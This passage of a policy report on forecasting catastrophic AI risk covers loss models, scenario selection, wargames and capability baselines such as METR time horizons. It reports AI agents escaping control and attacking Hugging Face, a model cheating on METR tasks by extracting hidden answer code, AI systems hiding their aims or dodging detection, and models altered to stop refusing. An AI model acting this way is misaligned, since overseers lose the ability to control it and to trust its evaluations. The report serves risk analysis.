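Models also omit any route to catastrophe that nobody has identified. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods therefore give lower bounds on risk, which makes them more useful for finding a serious danger than for certifying that a system is safe. An estimate meant as a lower bound can still exceed the true risk if the experts overestimated the risk from the routes they included.

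Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modelling of AI risk for their 2024 assessment. Researchers have made some progress since then, especially on cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe models that split an attack into standard steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Analysts have no equivalent list of steps for an AI system that escapes human control.

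Analysts have no past AI catastrophes to test their models on, but they can check how much a model's results change when they vary each input, and whether different experts' figures lead to the same ranking of the most important inputs. These checks can show that a model is a poor basis for policy, but not that it is accurate.

A more useful check would be to compare several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could disagree widely about yearly damage but agree that one protection is better than another. The ministers could then have some confidence in which protections to prioritise, even if they had little confidence in how large the budget should be. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the modellers had used different data and consulted different experts, because otherwise they might all have made the same mistake.

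### Putting a price on imagined catastrophes

All these methods require someone to think of the catastrophe first. Carpenter and colleagues pair scenario writers with underwriters in a method they call "dark speculation". An agency writes a story, and the underwriters estimate how often to expect such an event and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with losses from real events, publishes the result and writes another story.

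In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for a poison he can make cheaply from available materials. He gains access to a laboratory, makes five vials of a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people travel in those cars before the authorities close the system. An underwriter can examine each step separately, and an official can look for places to interrupt the plot, such as the laboratory's stock of chemicals.

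Their mathematical model uses the three classes of observed, imagined and unimagined events, and each new story moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one. The model then treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random, much as an insurer might treat earthquakes:

Expected yearly loss = Σₖ λₖ × ξₖ

Here, λₖ is the expected number of events of type k per year, and ξₖ is the average loss from each. The table shows how this might work, using invented figures.

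| Imagined event | Expected frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure stops bank payments for a week | Once in 50 years | £20 billion | £0.4 billion |
| AI-assisted attack disables the national grid | Once in 200 years | £400 billion | £2 billion |
| AI-assisted release of a new pathogen | Once in 1,000 years | £5 trillion | £5 billion |

If AI accidents that have already happened cost £1 billion a year, an analyst who relied only on the record would expect annual losses of £1 billion. An analyst who also used the table would expect £8.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow that the first analyst might think of some of the table's events without it. If she counted half of the additional £7.4 billion, her estimate would still be £3.7 billion too low.

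This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that underwriters' overestimates and underestimates of losses balance out. If they had estimated that the pathogen would appear once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, the total would have risen from £8.4 billion to £53.4 billion. An analyst who ignored all three stories would then have been closer to the right answer than one who used them. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that a frightening story could inflate estimates. They hope that independent underwriters will be sceptical, but they don't show that this happens.

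The American terrorism insurance programme, which Carpenter and colleagues draw on as a precedent, is less helpful here than it seems. It mainly asks insurers to estimate how much they would lose in an attack, which they can do partly from what they know about buildings, wages and medical costs. They don't have to estimate how likely an attack is, which is the harder part of what underwriters would have to do for AI under the proposal.

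The model also counts only sudden losses, not slow damage. It assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, although Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to come in clusters after someone discovers a new method. They add that criminals could learn from published stories. An AI system trying to avoid detection could also read the stories and choose something not on the list, so the researchers suggest keeping some secret.

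Carpenter and colleagues offer a theory and haven't tried the procedure on AI risks. They say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to use it. The ministers could reasonably pay for a trial, but they shouldn't yet treat its figures as better than other expert guesses. The stories may be useful sooner, because an official can fix a weakness that a writer has noticed even if nobody knows how likely anyone is to exploit it.

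### What the incidents of 2026 add

Some parts of the imagined catastrophes have now happened. Safety engineers call an event like the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face a precursor, because it includes some of the steps that could lead to a much worse accident. Analysts can use precursors to make a rough estimate:

Catastrophes per year = serious incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

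Past incidents mainly help analysts estimate how often serious incidents happen, and help less with the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. If there are four serious incidents a year and one in 10,000 would become a catastrophe, the expected rate of catastrophe is 0.04 per cent a year. If one in 100 would, it is 4 per cent. Four contained incidents can't show which chance is right, because at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence they rule out only a chance above about 53 per cent. Analysts would need about 300 contained incidents to rule out a chance above 1 per cent, and by then the systems would probably have changed too much for the early incidents to count.

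Even the number of incidents is hard to interpret. If reports double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, or companies may be running twice as many agents, looking harder for problems or disclosing more of what they find. Analysts also need to know how many times companies ran agents in similar conditions. Tests without the usual safeguards can show what a system is able to do, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

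People can also read the same incident in opposite ways, with those who fear a catastrophe pointing to the escape and sceptics pointing to the recovery. Suppose the worried camp had given such an escape a 90 per cent chance by the end of 2026, and the sceptics 30 per cent. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now be 75 per cent confident in the worried camp's view of escapes. But few people wrote down such forecasts beforehand, and almost anyone can explain afterwards why an event fits what they expected.

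The incidents still weaken the sceptical argument that AI agents would never do such things outside a story. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent could survive for months while people tried to shut it down, or gain lasting control over anything important.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides could learn most from events that happen often enough to count and that they expect at different rates. They might forecast whether an agent will operate for a month outside its developer's control, or whether criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital. Suppose one side gives each event a 30 per cent chance of happening within two years and the other gives it 10 per cent. If the events are independent, 20 to 26 of them would, on average, be enough to make one side's figures 20 times better supported than the other's. Twenty questions about the same language model's test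 scores wouldn't be enough, because their answers would tend to be correlated.

Surveys could also show whether learning about AI safety makes people more worried. Researchers could randomly assign some machine-learning experts to study the main arguments for and against the risk, assign the others to study something else, and compare their forecasts afterwards. If only the first group became more worried, that would suggest that safety specialists are worried partly because of what they've learned, and not only because worried people choose the field. Researchers would still have to check whether the first group's forecasts had become more accurate.

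Modellers could test their predictions in areas where records exist. Separate teams could use data up to 2025 to estimate losses from AI-assisted fraud in 2027, and rank the measures that would reduce them most. If their rankings agreed with each other and with what happened, ministers would have better grounds for using similar models to set priorities for cyberattacks, though the grounds would be weaker for loss of control because the teams would have far less data.

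Dark speculation could be tested in a similar way. The agency could mix accounts of real but little-known accidents with its invented stories, and remove the names and dates. It could then check whether the underwriters estimated the losses from those accidents roughly correctly, and whether they consistently overestimated losses from the more frightening ones. It could also seal its stories for five years, then check whether they or an ordinary risk register had included more of the incidents that happened in that time.

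These tests could show who makes better forecasts about AI's smaller harms. Sceptics could still argue, perhaps rightly, that skill at predicting fraud is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to humanity permanently losing power. Researchers can't test that safely, but they can measure how long companies and governments take to detect an escaped agent, find its copies and shut them down. As the systems improved, the superforecasters would have a reason to raise their estimate if that time kept growing, and Carlsmith would have a reason to lower his if it kept shrinking.

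## Which scenarios to include

The ministers have to decide which scenarios to test their whole programme against, just as researchers who time how long companies take to shut down an escaped agent first had to decide that escaped agents were worth studying. With a good enough model, a computer could test the programme against thousands of futures, but officials can read, discuss and rehearse only a few. If the ministers leave out a scenario that would have exposed a weakness, the programme will look safer than it is.

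### Four ways to choose

Suppose the ministers plan to split their budget between inspectors and hospitals, and have time to rehearse two of the six scenarios below (all figures are invented).

| Scenario | Chance within 20 years | Deaths | Would it change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to commit more fraud each year | 90% | Very few | No |
| An AI failure stops bank payments for a week | 30% | 100 | No |
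| Officials gradually stop overruling AI advice | 20% | None directly | Yes, they would train staff to work without it |
| An attack disables the power grid after months of warning | 10% | 5,000 | No |
| An attack disables the power grid without warning | 3% | 50,000 | Yes, they would buy generators |
| An AI system escapes control and kills everyone | 0.5% | 8 billion | No, nobody has suggested anything better |

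If the ministers choose the most likely scenarios, they will rehearse the fraud and the bank failure and miss the rare disasters, which account for almost all the expected deaths. Choosing by likelihood also works badly when the scenarios are detailed, because even the most likely one may be improbable. If a planner has thirty detailed scenarios and the most likely has a 5 per cent chance, preparing only for that one will probably be a mistake.

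If they chose the most damaging scenarios, they would include the extinction and the attack without warning. They would leave out the bank failure, which is ten times as likely as that attack and might be cheap to prevent. They might also spend half their time on a catastrophe they don't know how to make less likely.

Planners could choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, perhaps by pairing one in which an AI system escapes with one in which officials slowly stop overruling AI. The first is sudden and violent, while the second is gradual and might not look like a disaster. A varied set helps planners avoid preparing for the same problem several times. But they can only vary the features they have thought of, and two very different scenarios may call for the same response.

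The most immediately useful scenarios for the ministers are those that would change their decision. In this example, those are the attack without warning and the scenario in which officials stop overruling AI. Scenario discovery can find such cases using a computer model, but the results depend on which actions are already on the list. The extinction scenario wouldn't change the plan here, but that may only be because nobody has thought of a good enough response.

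A sensible compromise is to collect a varied set of scenarios and then cut those that wouldn't change the plan. Planners should still keep at least one disaster that none of their current options would prevent, because it gives them a reason to look for new options.

### Combining the answers to a few questions

Planners can generate varied scenarios by choosing several questions with two possible answers each and writing down every combination of answers. With k questions this gives 2ᵏ scenarios, so three questions give eight and ten give 1,024.

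British officials used this method for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), as the office's later *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes. With help from more than 70 experts, they chose five uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how widely people would use it, and international relations. They defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes in pairs and removed combinations that seemed implausible or contradictory. This left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

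Comparing outcomes in pairs saves a lot of work. Five two-way questions have ten possible answers, which form 40 pairs, excluding pairs of answers to the same question. If experts decide that slow technical progress can't occur together with very wide use of AI, that one judgement removes eight of the 32 possible combinations of answers. A wrong judgement would therefore mistakenly exclude a quarter of the futures, so planners should record why they rejected each pair.

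For the 2026 version, the officials made job losses a separate question from how widely people use AI. Six questions with two possible answers each would give 64 combinations. Scoring each outcome from 1 to 5, as the officials also did, would allow 15,625, but they again published only five scenarios. The table shows the scores for each scenario. Higher numbers mean more capable AI, wider access, better security, more use, more workers replaced and more international cooperation.

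| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The table has important gaps because extremely capable AI appears only in Take-Off, where security and cooperation have the worst ratings on the scale. No scenario shows AI becoming that capable while people keep it under control or countries cooperate to manage it. If their programme failed in Take-Off, the ministers couldn't tell whether the cause was the AI's ability, the poor security or the arms race. They could add a variant of Take-Off that changes only one of these.

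The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, although laws, costs or distrust might prevent this. It added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance risks with opportunities. This makes the set more useful to departments that hope to benefit from AI, but a minister preparing for catastrophes might have preferred a scenario about another kind of failure.

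Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices easier to see by asking three questions, each with two possible answers, about each of four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has already begun improving itself. When several scenarios fit the same combination of answers, they choose a more severe one. They acknowledge that another team would pick different questions and get different scenarios. Publishing the questions lets critics point out what is missing, though it doesn't remove the bias.

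### How official lists have gone wrong

In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to help the country prepare for emergencies. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

The Department of Homeland Security used these scenarios for its *Target Capabilities List* (2007), which set out what emergency services across the country should be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the choice of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism. This could happen if officials ranked abilities by the number of scenarios in which they would help. Investigating a terrorist cell could then score as many as 12 out of 15, while rescuing people from floods might score only one or two, even if nobody claimed that terrorist attacks were more common than floods.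 The scenarios also remained in use long after the threats had changed.

The British plans that failed against COVID-19 had a different flaw. Officials had considered a very large outbreak and an unfamiliar disease, but not a very large outbreak of an unfamiliar disease. The 2017 edition of the UK's *National Risk Register* said that pandemic influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100.

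Planners would have found the missing case if they had asked whether the disease was influenza and whether it would spread across the whole country. They might still have overlooked transmission by people without symptoms, which needed a third question. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its 2024 report on preparedness that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A year earlier, the Royal Academy of Engineering had reviewed the government's risk assessment and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, recommended a wider range of scenarios and closer attention to how risks affect each other.

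The UK's National Security Risk Assessment could cause a similar problem for AI, because it looks only two years ahead and excludes risks with a probability below one in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about one in 20,000 a year, so even this sceptical estimate is five times the minimum. But an assessor who expected the danger to arise in the 2030s would still have to leave it out because of the two-year limit.

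The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute one that could cause a sudden emergency. This describes AI-assisted fraud reasonably well, but officials who apply it to every AI risk may not prepare for a system that escapes human control within hours.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

In 2001, climate researchers argued over whether emissions scenarios should have probabilities, and their argument applies closely to AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and had deliberately given them no probabilities. It used these scenarios to project that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

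The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments couldn't use such a range without knowing how likely its upper end was. If the experts refused to estimate the probabilities, policymakers who knew less about the subject would have to guess. Some would probably treat all the scenarios as equally likely, although nobody had chosen them to be.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can assign probabilities to physical events they can measure repeatedly, but future emissions depend on political and economic choices people haven't yet made. They worried that numbers based on expert opinion would hide this uncertainty.

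The people who write AI scenarios for governments have mostly sided with Grübler and Nakicenovic and left out probabilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, but decline to assign probabilities to them. The UK's officials also left likelihoods out of their five scenarios.

Schneider's worry still applies. A minister who treated the OECD's four futures as equally likely would give rapidly accelerating AI a 25 per cent chance. With the UK's five, she would give it 20 per cent. If officials then split Slow Burn into two versions, the figure would fall to 17 per cent, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. Mengesha and colleagues likewise note that the mix of cases in their own scenarios acts as hidden weights if planners count them all equally.

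Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection also applies strongly to AI, because a few companies and governments could change the course of AI development. But it doesn't rule out conditional probabilities. The UK scenarios assume that the British government takes no new action. Experts could estimate how likely the Take-Off scenario is under that assumption, and how likely it would be if the government adopted a particular policy. They would still have to guess what the United States and China would do.

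The ministers don't need a probability for every scenario. As with the inspection programme, they could work out how likely Take-Off would have to be for them to change their plan, then ask their advisers only whether it is more likely than that. If the advisers disagreed, the ministers would still have to make a judgement, even if the scenarios left out the probabilities.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

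A scenario has to be detailed enough for people to work out what they would do, but every detail is another thing that could turn out differently. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first. The invasion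 supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

A planner can make the reverse mistake by dismissing an outcome because one story about it is unlikely, when it may happen in many other ways. If ten independent stories each have a 5 per cent chance (again an invented figure) and all end in a long blackout, the chance of a blackout is about 40 per cent. Planners should therefore use detailed stories to find weaknesses, but ask experts about the probability of the broad outcome.

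The best-known detailed AI story is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In the story, a leading American company uses AI to automate its own research in 2027, while China tries to catch up. In one ending, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, although a small group of them holds most of the power.

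The story was detailed enough to check. In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had forecast, while most of their less measurable predictions were on track. At that speed, something they had expected two years after publication would take about three. This is a much better test than most scenarios get, but it covers only the early and least dramatic part of the story, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI system would later deceive its developers or kill anyone.

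### The sets that governments use

The OECD's four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do some tasks that take a person hours, but still makes unreliable statements and needs a lot of help. If progress slows, it can also do clearly defined tasks that take days. If progress continues, it can do many professional tasks that take a month. In the fastest scenario, it matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of thinking. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four, and the experts they consulted agreed.

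Their analysis used information available up to October 2025, so the stalled future no longer describes where AI might stop. Even the slowest UK scenarios, published the following June, assume that AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was then. Progress could still halt suddenly, but AI would now be more capable when it did. Planners should expect to revise the slow end of the range at least as often as the fast end.

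The OECD paper is most useful for deciding what AI might be able to do, because it is mainly about capabilities. The five UK scenarios add jobs, security and international relations, and include a harmful system that hides its aims. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that even these scenarios describe possible worlds without describing what a government would need to be able to do in them. For example, they don't specify who has the power to shut down a data centre.

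The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a narrower purpose. Its *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* describes a workshop and scenario-planning exercise that the IMF held in December 2025 with a research initiative at the University of Virginia. News Ghana reports that Bo Li, the IMF's deputy managing director, later described two scenarios, one in which AI spreads slowly and unevenly and one in which it spreads quickly and widely. He warned governments against basing policy on a single view of how fast AI will improve or spread. Two scenarios are easy to remember, and they may be enough for a finance ministry that wants to know whether its tax revenue would hold up after a rapid loss of jobs. They are too few for planning against catastrophes, because AI could spread slowly through the economy and still help someone carry out an attack.

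### Few sets go beyond 2030

The OECD and UK scenarios all focus on 2030, as do those in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), which combine different rates of AI progress with different levels of worker skill. In 2030, the ministers' twenty-year programme would still have sixteen years to run. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) includes illustrative growth paths into the 2030s, but they are about productivity.

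UK officials add a short "Outlook to 2040" to each scenario and warn that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period. These outlooks contain some of the most serious possibilities. In the outlook for Take-Off, AI systems might use cyberattacks or dangerous science to gain power, and the most extreme version threatens human existence. In the outlook for Slow Burn, a sudden breakthrough surprises institutions after years of disappointing progress. Someone planning over decades could reasonably develop both outlooks into full scenarios.

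The sets also give little space to a slow loss of human influence, in which people keep handing decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. It appears in some of the UK scenarios, such as Transformation Economy, where people override AI systems less and less, and Take-Off, where they approve recommendations they barely understand. But no scenario is mainly about this process, so a department that wanted to prepare for it would have to piece it together from several scenarios.

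Slow changes are awkward to rehearse. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. As an invented example, suppose officials overrule AI advice in 20 per cent of cases this year, and that share falls by 15 per cent each year. After twenty years they would overrule it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but no single year would look like an emergency. The decline could also mean that the advice had become much better, so a useful scenario would have to describe what people could no longer do, such as run a benefits office for a week after switching the AI off.

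### What games and pre-mortems produce

In RAND's Infinite Potential games, which include the Robot Insurgency exercise, participants decide how they would respond to a scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten more games, all based on one scenario. The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and specialists. They had to respond to a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI, while governments and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons.

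The participants gave the highest priority to better disease monitoring and early warning. Their other recommendations depended on a few questions they disagreed about. Some were factual, such as whether AI merely makes biological attacks easier or changes what attackers can do. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them, when a rival's actions would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Identifying these questions is probably the most useful result of the games, because the ministers can settle them before an emergency.

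The preference for disease monitoring is weaker evidence because all ten games used a pandemic, so players had little reason to ask for stronger power grids. RAND also reports on 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, that used five other scenarios, including a cyberattack and energy crises in Europe and Korea. A recommendation that recurred across these scenarios would deserve more confidence than one that came only from the pandemic games.

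A study from the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center used a pre-mortem, in which people assume that a disaster has already happened and work out what caused it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the team deliberately chose one of the more dramatic scenarios, a major terrorist attack carried out with AI. They defined a major attack as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds that some AI laws use.

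Working backwards, they concluded that the attacker would probably use either a model with published weights or a poorly protected one that its developer still controlled. Casper says a developer that keeps control of its model can remove dangerous research from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and watch for users who keep asking about biological hazards. These protections work much less well once anyone can download and alter the model. He found about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified to keep them from refusing harmful requests.

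The pre-mortem therefore gives the ministers specific places to intervene. It doesn't show how likely the attack is, because it assumes the attack happens. Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen" and that the risk is credible within a year or two, but he bases this on how quickly dangerous abilities spread and on recent cyber incidents. The threshold is also far below the million deaths that counted as a catastrophe in the 2025 survey of AI specialists. Protections against a small group of terrorists may do little against an AI system trying to escape.

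Neither method can show that a recommended measure would work. Players can order a cloud company to shut down its machines and assume that it obeys, and people who know they are in an exercise may take risks they would avoid in office. The organisers could at least test how much the advice depends on the scenario by randomly assigning similar officials to a pandemic, a cyberattack or a slow loss of influence, giving every group the same budget, and comparing what they buy. If all the groups paid for the same emergency communications, the ministers could be fairly sure that the choice of scenario wasn't the reason.

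## What can serve as a baseline for AI

Once the ministers have chosen their scenarios, they need a way to tell which one is getting closer. London's flood planners can look at the gauge at Southend. Its readings have a known connection to the harm, because engineers can work out from them when the water will come over a wall.

People already measure many things about AI, and the candidates for a baseline fall into four groups.

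| Candidate | What it measures | Length of record | Distance from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, chips, electricity, spending | Resources for building and running AI | Since 2010 or earlier for computing power | Far, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an attacker |
| Benchmarks, time horizons, indices | What models can do in tests | A few years at most before a test becomes too easy | Closer, but someone still has to use the ability, or fail to control it |
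| Adoption | How many people and firms use AI, and for what | Mostly since late 2022 | Depends on whether they could manage without it |
| Incident counts | Failures and attacks that someone noticed and reported | Since about 2020 | Closest, but only for harms much smaller than a catastrophe |

### Counting chips and money

The inputs are the most like a tide gauge. Companies publish their capital spending, and electricity suppliers meter data centres. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

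Even this steady trend gives a wide range of forecasts over a decade. Fourfold annual growth for ten years multiplies computing power by a million, and sixfold growth multiplies it by 60 million. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. The largest training runs cost up to about $1 billion, and if that tripled every year (an invented rate), a single run would cost $59 trillion after ten years, roughly twice the annual output of the United States. Growth would have to slow before then, but we can't tell from past figures when it will.

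Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year (also an invented figure), a model that needs a huge data centre today would need less than a fifty-thousandth of that computing power in ten years. A fixed limit on computing power would then miss many dangerous models. Sarma and colleagues add that such limits encourage developers to stay just below them.

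### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the leading model scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and many later models scored in the high 80s, which made the test barely useful for comparing them. Some of the improvement may not have been real. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

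Harder tests may not stay useful for much longer. ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in May 2025, uses unfamiliar puzzles so that models can't rely on memorised answers. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 per cent on it by February 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, early models scored about 8 to 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 37 per cent. Within two years of its release, a leading benchmark often no longer distinguishes between the best models.

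Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, with one such program and 62.7 per cent with the neutral version. Both figures are accurate, but a planner who recorded either one without the test conditions would mislead later planners.

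Because each test is useful for only a short time, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into a single Capabilities Index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the index as a general IQ score for AI and notes that scores have risen steadily for years. But a point on the index has no meaning outside it, unlike a centimetre of water, which anyone can compare with the height of a wall.

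### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each of a set of mostly software tasks takes a human expert, and then see which ones a model can complete. They fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length of task, which can be written as:

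P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here, t is the time a person needs, b is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model may finish them much faster.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the level of reliability required. For example, if b is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of four hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes. A hospital that wants to rely on AI should look at the 99 per cent horizon, though the 50 per cent horizon may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

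METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and their times are based on people who are new to the problem. Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap, but Naam says people had estimated it at up to tenfold.

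### A gauge that keeps changing

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. This raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because some were no longer available.

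The new tasks soon became too easy as well. By February, METR (2026) was calling the set "nearly saturated", and it now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) reported its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

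| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares measuring the model to using a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR didn't consider any of the measurements robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was close to others of its time, so it used the trend to support the measurement, when a trend would normally be drawn from measurements.

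Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on work with checkable answers remained exponential, but when AI models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the time horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months.

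### Ten years of doubling

A planner might hope to extrapolate METR's trend the way flood engineers extrapolate sea-level rise. The table shows the results for the three doubling times METR gave in January, which differ mainly in the period they cover.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 400,000 times |
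| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 million times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 2 trillion times |

In January the longest horizon in METR's new series was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the slowest trend continues, an AI system in 2036 could complete a task that would take one person about 1,000 years. If the fastest trend continues, it could complete one that would take 6 billion years. Nobody could design such tasks or find out how long they take a person, so at some point the measure would become meaningless.

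Choosing a single starting date wouldn't help much. A doubling time of 207 days is well within METR's margin of error for the longest series, but using it would halve the ten-year figure to about 200,000. The ministers could reasonably use these trends to prepare for next year's models, but they shouldn't base the second half of a twenty-year programme on them.

The trend may have changed again. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Naam cites two economists who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence.

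### Which signals deserve most weight

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to judge when human-level AI might arrive. They give a high rating to growth in computing power, capital investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the regular relationship between computing power and performance, and a low rating to predictions of a particular year and forecasts of economic effects.

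The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict anything. Even by that standard, the high rating for the movement of forecasts seems generous. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose leaders wrote *AI 2027*, made its forecasts for automated coding earlier, in one case moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. It said this was partly because it had switched to METR's new set of tasks. A minister who treated METR's trend and this forecast as two separate warnings would count some of the same evidence twice.

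Adoption isn't on the list, and it would be hard to rate. The number of users is a poor measure of how much people depend on a technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. Users' own estimates of its benefits aren't reliable either. In a METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

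### Forecasts that change the result

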